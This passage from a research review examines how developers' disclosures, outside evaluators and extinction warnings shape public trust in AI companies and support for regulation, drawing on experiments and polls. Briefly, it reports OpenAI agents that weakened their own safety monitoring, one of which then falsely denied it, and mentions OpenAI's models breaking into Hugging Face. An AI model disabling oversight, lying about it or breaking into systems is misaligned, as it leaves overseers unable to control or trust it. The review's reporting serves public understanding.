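Outside evaluators could in principle solve this problem, because they can check what a company leaves out. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that these organizations publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

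Such access is a better signal of honesty than a press release if it would hurt a dishonest company more than an honest one. A company with serious faults to hide would risk having an evaluator find and publish them. The strength of the signal therefore depends on what the evaluators can see and how much the company can redact. Few people will read the terms of access that set these limits.

METR has already published criticism of an Anthropic risk report. On 20 October, it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring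 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader could reasonably think better of Anthropic's honesty after this, since it had let in a critic and could not stop the criticism, but should probably feel less sure that its models are safe. We can only guess how many people read the review and whether either reaction was common among them. In the Singapore experiment, participants preferred companies that followed outside standards to those that followed only their own, but following an outside standard is different from letting in an outside inspector. The advisory board that impressed Slovic's students also had more power than METR, because it could shut the plant down.

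### Trusting the company and trusting its product

A question about "trust in OpenAI" mixes judgements about the company's honesty with judgements about its products' reliability, and an admission may push the two in opposite directions. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Admitting that it doesn't understand its own product shows some candour, but it doesn't give people a reason to trust an agent with their bank account.

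The stealing-thunder research suggests that a company seems slightly more honest when it discloses a fault itself than when someone else exposes it. The research gives less reason to expect people to think the product safer than they did before they heard of the fault. A company may still benefit overall if customers value the assurance that it will tell them about the next fault. That benefit would come from a long record of prompt disclosure, so an experiment with a single announcement would miss it.

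A good test for AI would randomly assign people to read a description of a developer that mentions no incident, one that includes the developer's own account of an incident, or one that includes a journalist's account of the same incident. They would then answer separate questions about whether the company would tell them of a fault and whether they would let its AI agent handle their money. The difference in answers between the two accounts would show how much trust the company gains by disclosing the incident itself instead of leaving it to a journalist. A company that thinks it can keep the fault quiet would need to compare its own account with no mention of the incident, to see how much trust it loses by admitting it.

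## Whether developers' warnings make people more worried

People who read that AI could destroy humanity become slightly more likely to think it capable of doing so. Researchers don't yet know whether the warning is more or less effective when it comes from a developer. Most experiments change only the message, and the few that change the speaker have mostly compared people who don't sell AI.

### Headlines about extinction

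*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the message. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophes that AI might cause, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

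Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. For each outcome, they rated whether AI could cause it, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
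| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
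| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The clearest result, found in two separate samples, is that readers rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. The effect of 0.28 points was small, equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the scale's length, and it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

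It is also unclear whether readers became more worried. For the capability question, respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think AI is capable of causing a disaster without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that this question mixed different judgements and added separate questions on likelihood and impact. But their main article gives no estimate of how much the catastrophe headlines changed the perceived likelihood or impact of existential harm. They describe the result as increased concern, which is a slightly stronger claim than answers to the capability question support.

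### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the developers' warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. The best evidence for this in the three experiments is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. That fall narrowly missed the adjusted significance threshold, and the effect was in the opposite direction in the larger third study. A calculation from the third study's published p-values indicates that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for the perceived capability, likelihood or impact of immediate harms.

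Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. So the headlines do not seem to have replaced worry about immediate harms with worry about existential ones, though participants answered only a few minutes after reading them.

Warnings about extinction could still distract governments and newspapers from other AI risks, even if they do not distract the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A person can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has no time left for deepfakes.

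### One sentence or a whole article

How much text people read seems to matter a good deal. In an experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors, some participants read one sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference on its own.

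In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with much longer texts. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read a parallel article on its risks, including errors, lost jobs and surveillance. On a scale from 1 to 7, the benefits article raised people's expectations for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points relative to the control group, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80 points. The risks article also reduced trust in science to solve problems (by 0.22 points) and slightly increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21).

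The comparison with the control group doesn't reliably show that bad news about AI is twice as powerful as good news. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. If hasty respondents feel differently about AI, the control group's average is a poor baseline for both articles. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both, and that gap was 1.2 points. This is a large effect for a single reading, but most of the negative article was about everyday harms, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an extinction warning.

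### Worry and the willingness to act

A message can frighten people without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages.

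Messages about jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't call them all important. It measures how the messages rank and how far apart they are, but not whether any of them would get people to act. Existential risk could finish last in every comparison even if every respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, but would sign a little more eagerly after reading the ones about jobs. The result could be the same if the extinction messages persuaded nobody.

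Three messages is also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning that respondents chose its other messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this applies to AI. They work partly for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they designed their test to find the best campaign message and did not measure worry. Their ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a reader may come to see AI as more dangerous and still be more willing to write to a representative about jobs.

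### An evening with a convinced speaker

People who spend an hour on the argument may change their minds more than people who spend a minute or two reading five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

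Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median can jump a whole range when only a few people cross a boundary.

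| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which fits the idea that one more warning has less effect than the first.

However, the event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their initial estimate was ten times that of the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey, who put the probability at 5%. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the comparison, and some of those who stayed may have felt pressure to give a higher answer. Soares also isn't a developer, so although he was selling a book, he had no AI products to advertise.

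### A scientist or a journalist

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the message and the speaker separately. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes huge amounts of energy, or to read nothing. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

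| Change from the control group | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's responses depended heavily on the message and hardly at all on who delivered it. The speaker made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. With about 14 outcomes and two kinds of text, we would expect one or two such differences by chance.

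These results don't show that people would react the same way to a scientist and to Sam Altman. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither speaker had an obvious stake in the answer. The gap in trust between a scientist and a journalist is probably much smaller than the gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference, but we can't infer from it how people react to a company talking about its own product.

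The unfavourable text also affected opinions on matters it did not discuss. People who read about AI's energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, on the same 200-point scale. The affect heuristic would explain this. A developer who warned about one danger might therefore make people more worried about others. The favourable text did not make people similarly more optimistic, perhaps because it focused on energy use in buildings.

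### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The only test that used developers' own warnings was a set of focus groups. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and women responded to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants were told to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

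For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a description of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

But the change in the script does not show that incidents persuade people better than executives do. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and does not report how many people took part.

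Even without the other changes, the comparison would mix two effects. Let *e* be the effect of citing the executives, *h* the effect of describing the incident and *c* the combined effect of everything else that differed. The second round then scores higher than the first by

*h* − *e* + *c*.

Suppose the difference was 20 points. The incident may have added 20 and the executives nothing, or the incident may have added 10 while the executives' names had lowered the result by 10. *h* could also be 5, *e* −5 and *c* 10. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to four scripts: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither.

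Still, the incident itself plausibly caused much of the worry. People judge an event more likely when they can easily recall a similar one (the availability heuristic). The break-in was also a signal in Slovic's sense. If this is right, developers may frighten people more by admitting what their models have done than by predicting what future models will do.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning about AI catastrophe to both a developer and another speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts read warnings by different authors, but the warnings also made different arguments, so a difference in reactions could come from the author or the argument.

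Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would read a paragraph about rogue agents under Amodei's name, a second would read the same paragraph under a university scientist's name, and a third would read it unsigned. The unsigned version is needed to tell whether Amodei's name weakens the warning or the scientist's name strengthens it. A fourth group would read nothing, to show whether the paragraph worries people at all.

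It would need to be fairly large. Suppose the scientist's warning raises concern by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as the catastrophe headlines did for perceived capability, and the developer's raises it by half as much. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 (an invented but reasonable figure), an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.14 points requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2²/0.14² ≈ 1,150

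people in each group. The four groups together would then need about 4,600 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. Focus groups are far too small for this.

Researchers would also have to measure worry, trust in the speaker and support for regulation in the same people, because a warning could affect each differently. The experiments so far have measured one or two of the three. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second study, but their main article doesn't report the result. Brodeur and colleagues asked people about their beliefs and about regulation, but didn't measure whether the text changed their trust in whoever delivered it. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) examined how talk of AI's risks or progress affects trust and fear in Germany.

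*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how their perceived risk and their trust in AI, AI companies and government relate to their support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. But the survey didn't randomly assign anyone to hear a warning. Even if worried people favour a ban, it can't show whether a warning would make more people worried and in favour of one.

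### How a warning spreads

People mostly learn about a 3,800-word essay by the head of an AI company from a headline, a politician mocking it or a video explaining it, rather than by reading it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a theory of this process, called the social amplification of risk.

The theory treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through many "stations" on its way to the public, including scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners and friends. Each station passes on some of the information and adds an interpretation. Heavy coverage, disputes among experts over the facts, dramatic reporting and words with frightening associations all strengthen the signal. People may then avoid a product, shun a place or demand new laws. Those reactions have further effects, sometimes on companies that had nothing to do with the original event,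 as happened in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island.

Stations can also weaken a signal. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but no one is to blame for it and it gets little news coverage.

Amodei's September essay had several advantages as a public warning. Three rival chief executives endorsed it the same day, which was itself newsworthy. The objections from Zuckerberg and Huang could have either increased or reduced public worry, because they reassured people about the danger but also kept the dispute in the news.

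Some campaigners pay established creators to reach more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. View counts don't measure whether the videos changed viewers' minds.

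Search data suggest that the developers' most famous warning drew a little public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but were very low even then. The international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November hardly affected them. In August 2025, news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot produced a far larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. However, people who had already read about the extinction statement had little need to search for it, so searches are only a rough measure of attention and an even rougher measure of worry.

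Critics of the theory object that "amplification" implies that the true strength of the signal is known. Experts disagree about the danger of AI catastrophe, so nobody can say how strong a warning about it should sound. The theory is also hard to refute, because a strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. It is most useful as a reminder that a warning's effect in an experiment differs from its effect on a country. If a warning raises the share of people who are worried by five percentage points among those who notice it, and 40% of adults notice it, the national share rises by only two points.

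### Before and after September 2026

The September call for a slowdown looks like a natural test, because developers' warnings had never been so prominent. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people both before and after the call whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
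| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was similar, the margin on the change between them is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the two-point fall is well within sampling error. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7, which is some evidence against a large jump in pessimism.

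The earlier rise of 11 points, between April 2025 and March 2026, is too large to be explained by sampling error. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people worried that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs came out early in this period, in May 2025, and may have contributed. But people were also using AI more. The share who had used it for research rose from 37% to 51%, according to the March Quinnipiac University Poll, and people may have drawn their own conclusions from using it about what it could do to their jobs.

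The harm question is also poorly suited to the September warnings, which were about rogue agents and the loss of human control. Someone might come to fear an AI takeover in five years and still expect AI to be useful at work in the meantime. Quinnipiac's question about human survival fits the warnings better, but the pollster reported no March result for it.

Other repeated surveys can't fill the gap yet. Semafor reported a rise in negative answers in the Bentley-Gallup survey, but that rise came before September, as did Pew's latest figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished a survey in July that could serve as a baseline, but its margin of error was 3.5 points, so a second wave of the same size would detect only changes of more than about 4.9 points. Of the five surveys that Roser compared, only the October survey by Ipsos was conducted entirely after the call. YouGov described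 concern about AI as "rising quickly" in the title of its report on a poll of 18–21 September, but we would need to know how much of the rise came before the 12th.

Even a clear change between March and September would have many possible causes, including the break-in at Hugging Face, the AI employees' statement, the resignation at Anthropic, the Medicare breach and the election campaign. Some of these events could have raised worry while the companies' promises of outside evaluators lowered it, leaving the average unchanged.

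A survey already under way on 12 September would provide much better evidence. If a pollster had interviewed a random group of people each day from the 8th to the 16th, those interviewed just before the essay should have been similar to those interviewed just after it, and few other events would have happened between the interviews. The Politico poll that asked whether AI could destroy humanity began on the 13th, so it included no interviews from before the essay.

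## Whether developers' statements weaken demand for regulation

People can see less need for regulation when a company already seems responsible. If Anthropic already lets outside evaluators inspect its models, for example, a voter may see less reason for Congress to require inspections. A developer's warning about AI risk could increase demand for regulation by worrying people, while the safety promises that come with it could reduce that demand by reassuring them. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI developers, so the closest evidence concerns companies' promises about the environment and animal welfare.

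### Promises that head off stricter laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest self-restraint to prevent much stricter laws. They ran experiments on three groups that often demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Each group received information about voluntary programmes in which companies limit their environmental damage. Some of the laws in question were drastic, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

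The voluntary programmes were fairly modest, yet they dissuaded all three groups from seeking the stricter laws. Companies would gain less if they could reassure only inattentive voters, because activists would keep pressing for a law and officials could still write one.

The effect of companies' promises on demand for a law depended on how many companies took part. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they wrote that the effects were strongest when all of them joined. Under the later wording, a promise by one or two companies could still weaken that demand a little.

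A company's promise can also increase support for regulation. In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce that they are adopting a politically contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs or using sustainable forestry, the announcement can increase support for a law requiring it, although the effect depends on people's political orientation. People might conclude from such an announcement that the companies have dealt with the problem, or they might notice for the first time that there is a problem to regulate.

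These results are compatible because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about requiring every company to do what some already did voluntarily, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programmes. A supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the change is affordable, which is a reason to require it of everyone, but the switch may also make a ban on egg farming seem excessive.

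If the same is true of AI, the promises of September 2026 could increase support for a law requiring outside evaluators but reduce support for a pause in development. A pollster who asked only about "regulation" might miss both effects.

How much a company gains by heading off a law also depends on how likely the law is. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad built a mathematical model of a company and activists who can boycott it. In the model, if there is a government regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent regulation, and the activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. Without a regulator, being able to restrain itself hurts the company, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to make it do so. American AI developers are between these two cases, since Congress could regulate them but the president opposes doing so.

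### Getting every developer to join

If promises work best when a whole industry joins, Amodei's call of 12 September probably did little to weaken demand for a law. Four days later, only Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to embedded evaluators, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected to the call. The White House accord of 29 September came closer to meeting Malhotra and colleagues' condition, because Meta and Nvidia signed it too. But all six signatories were American, and people who worry about Chinese AI may not regard them as the whole industry.

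When the risks are small, developers who keep their safety promises reduce the total risk even if one developer is careless, just as factories that cut their emissions reduce total pollution even if one factory doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If four of them cut their own chance to 0.2%, the total falls to about 3%.

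But the most careful companies may be the most willing to promise. If the fifth developer's chance were 10% instead of 2%, the other four could bring the total down only from about 17% to 11%, so a voter who felt reassured because four of the five developers had signed would be overlooking most of the danger.

Competition law also makes it risky for developers to act together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In general, American law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products but lets each reach the same decision independently. The lawsuit may therefore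 depend largely on whether a series of public endorsements counts as an agreement.

The lawsuit gives developers an honest reason to want the government involved. A company can lawfully slow down alone, but that does little to slow its competitors, and a joint promise may get them all sued. A law, or the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested, would remove the problem. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

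### Trust in AI companies and support for restrictions

People who trust AI companies more are less inclined to restrict them. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues report this pattern in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, based on their 2023 survey. The respondents came from online panels and matched the population on traits such as age, education and income.

The researchers measured trust in the industry by asking how much people trusted the companies, whether they trusted the creators of language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted creators to control all current and future versions of an AI. The measure of support for slowing AI down covered public campaigns as well as government regulation. The measure of support for bans covered smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and AI with feelings or consciousness.

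The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of trust or in perceived risk. The researchers held constant the other listed factors and traits such as age and political orientation.

| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
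| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

Among otherwise similar people, those whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher (1.83 points on a seven-point scale) supported slowing AI about 0.4 points less, also on a seven-point scale. After the researchers accounted for perceived risk, this difference shrank to about 0.2 points, and the link between trust in companies and support for bans disappeared (+0.05, too small to distinguish from zero).

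Trust in the companies may make AI seem less dangerous, and people who see less danger may want fewer restrictions. Or fear of AI may lead people to distrust the companies. A general enthusiasm for technology may also lead some people to trust the companies, see little risk and dislike regulation. All three explanations fit these figures, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation.

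The measures of trust and risk also overlap. Someone who believes creators can control all future AI will probably not expect it to cause human extinction, the subject of one of the four risk questions. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from measuring nearly the same belief twice.

The link between trust in companies and support for bans also depended on how the researchers measured trust in government. When they used one question instead of three, the coefficient for trust in companies was −0.07 and no longer statistically significant, even before they included perceived risk.

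That change also reduced the coefficient for trust in government, from 0.23 to 0.09 when predicting support for slowing AI. Both dropped questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People may support a slowdown more because they think the government could enforce one than because they trust it. If so, a developer could weaken demand for regulation just by convincing people that AI moves too fast for any law to control.

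### Adding up worry and trust

A statement that raises both worry and trust can increase or reduce support for regulation, depending on how much it changes each and how strongly each affects support. Suppose that Amodei's essay directly raises a reader's worry by 0.10 standard deviations and trust in Anthropic by 0.20. Suppose also that each standard deviation of worry raises support for regulation by 0.50, and each standard deviation of trust lowers it by 0.15. These numbers are invented, and they represent causal effects, which the survey's coefficients do not.

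Multiplying along each path gives +0.050 for worry and −0.030 for trust, so the essay increases support by 0.020. The total becomes negative only if trust rises by more than

0.10 × 0.50/0.15 ≈ 0.33.

But trust may also reduce worry, because readers who trust Anthropic expect it to handle the danger. If each standard-deviation increase in trust lowers worry by 0.30, this adds a further path, from trust to worry.

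| Path | Calculation | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| More worry | 0.10 × 0.50 | +0.050 |
| More trust | 0.20 × −0.15 | −0.030 |
| More trust, and so less worry | 0.20 × −0.30 × 0.50 | −0.030 |
| Total | | −0.010 |

The same essay now slightly reduces support for regulation. Each standard deviation increase in trust lowers support by 0.30 standard deviations, half of it by reducing worry. The essay otherwise raises support by 0.05 standard deviations, so its total effect on support is negative if it raises trust by more than 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17 standard deviations.

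An experiment that measured only support for regulation would almost certainly detect no effect. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations in support, compared with about 400 for the change of 0.20 in trust.

A statement that makes people trust a company less would increase support for regulation along every path in the table. A warning that seems hypocritical could easily reduce trust, as could an admission that makes the company look incompetent. Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the reassuring effect may be small for many of them, though people who start with little trust also have more room to gain it.

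### How much regulation Americans want

Most Americans are not content to leave AI to the companies, despite the companies' promises. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% called it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% somewhat important. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly.

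Fewer people want AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. The Express Tribune reports that 48% of respondents to the Politico poll said AI was "good enough" and that its development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters.

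Poll results depend heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies.

| Stricter option | Looser option | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
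| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Most voters chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only a fifth did when the alternative was mandatory standards. The standards were probably more attractive because their description mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control.

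A question about data centres produced a similar result. When the alternative was to build a local data centre without any rules specific to AI, 57% of respondents would ban it. When the alternative included mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. This resembles what Malhotra and colleagues found, since offering a moderate measure reduced support for a drastic one. But the pollsters did not test whether a company's promise of the same safeguards would reduce support for a ban as much as mandatory ones did.

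Voters clearly preferred required review to voluntary review, which suggests that most don't consider a promise a substitute for a law. But they were comparing the two side by side. In practice, a company makes its promise first, and people then decide whether a law is still worth pushing for. A voter could prefer required review in a survey and still lose interest in a law once Anthropic had let the evaluators in.

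High demand in September also doesn't show that the promises had no effect, because demand might have been even higher without them. Neither the AP-NORC poll nor the Quinnipiac poll is a good test of whether the White House accord reassured people. The AP-NORC interviews ended on 28 September, the day before the companies signed the accord, and Quinnipiac published its results the day after the signing.

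### Safety, innovation and who writes the rules

People in other countries also tend to want safety rules, but they agree less on who should write them. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4.

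The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals that differ in several randomly assigned features. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% versus 44% of the time). This gap understates their preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

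Preferences about who should write the rules were much weaker. The same calculation gives government proposals about 53% of the choices when one proposal came from a government and the other from technology firms. Being the first of the two proposals helped more, since people chose the first one 56% of the time. (The random assignment keeps this habit from distorting the other results.)

| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
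|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

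Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People who want safety rules may be fairly content with rules that technology firms write, as long as the aim is safety. This leaves more room for companies to satisfy the public by regulating themselves than the American polls suggest. Respondents also showed no preference for government when the proposals concerned the workplace.

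Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation and agreed more that AI requires regulation. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with wanting regulation, which seems to conflict with the American data from 2023. But they held perceived risk constant, which would hide most of trust's effect if trust reduces demand for regulation mainly by making AI seem safer. Their question about whether AI requires regulation was also much milder than one about slowing or banning it.

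### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

People can want AI oversight without knowing who should provide it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. They asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Of the respondents, 78% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

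When the researchers asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another answer picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

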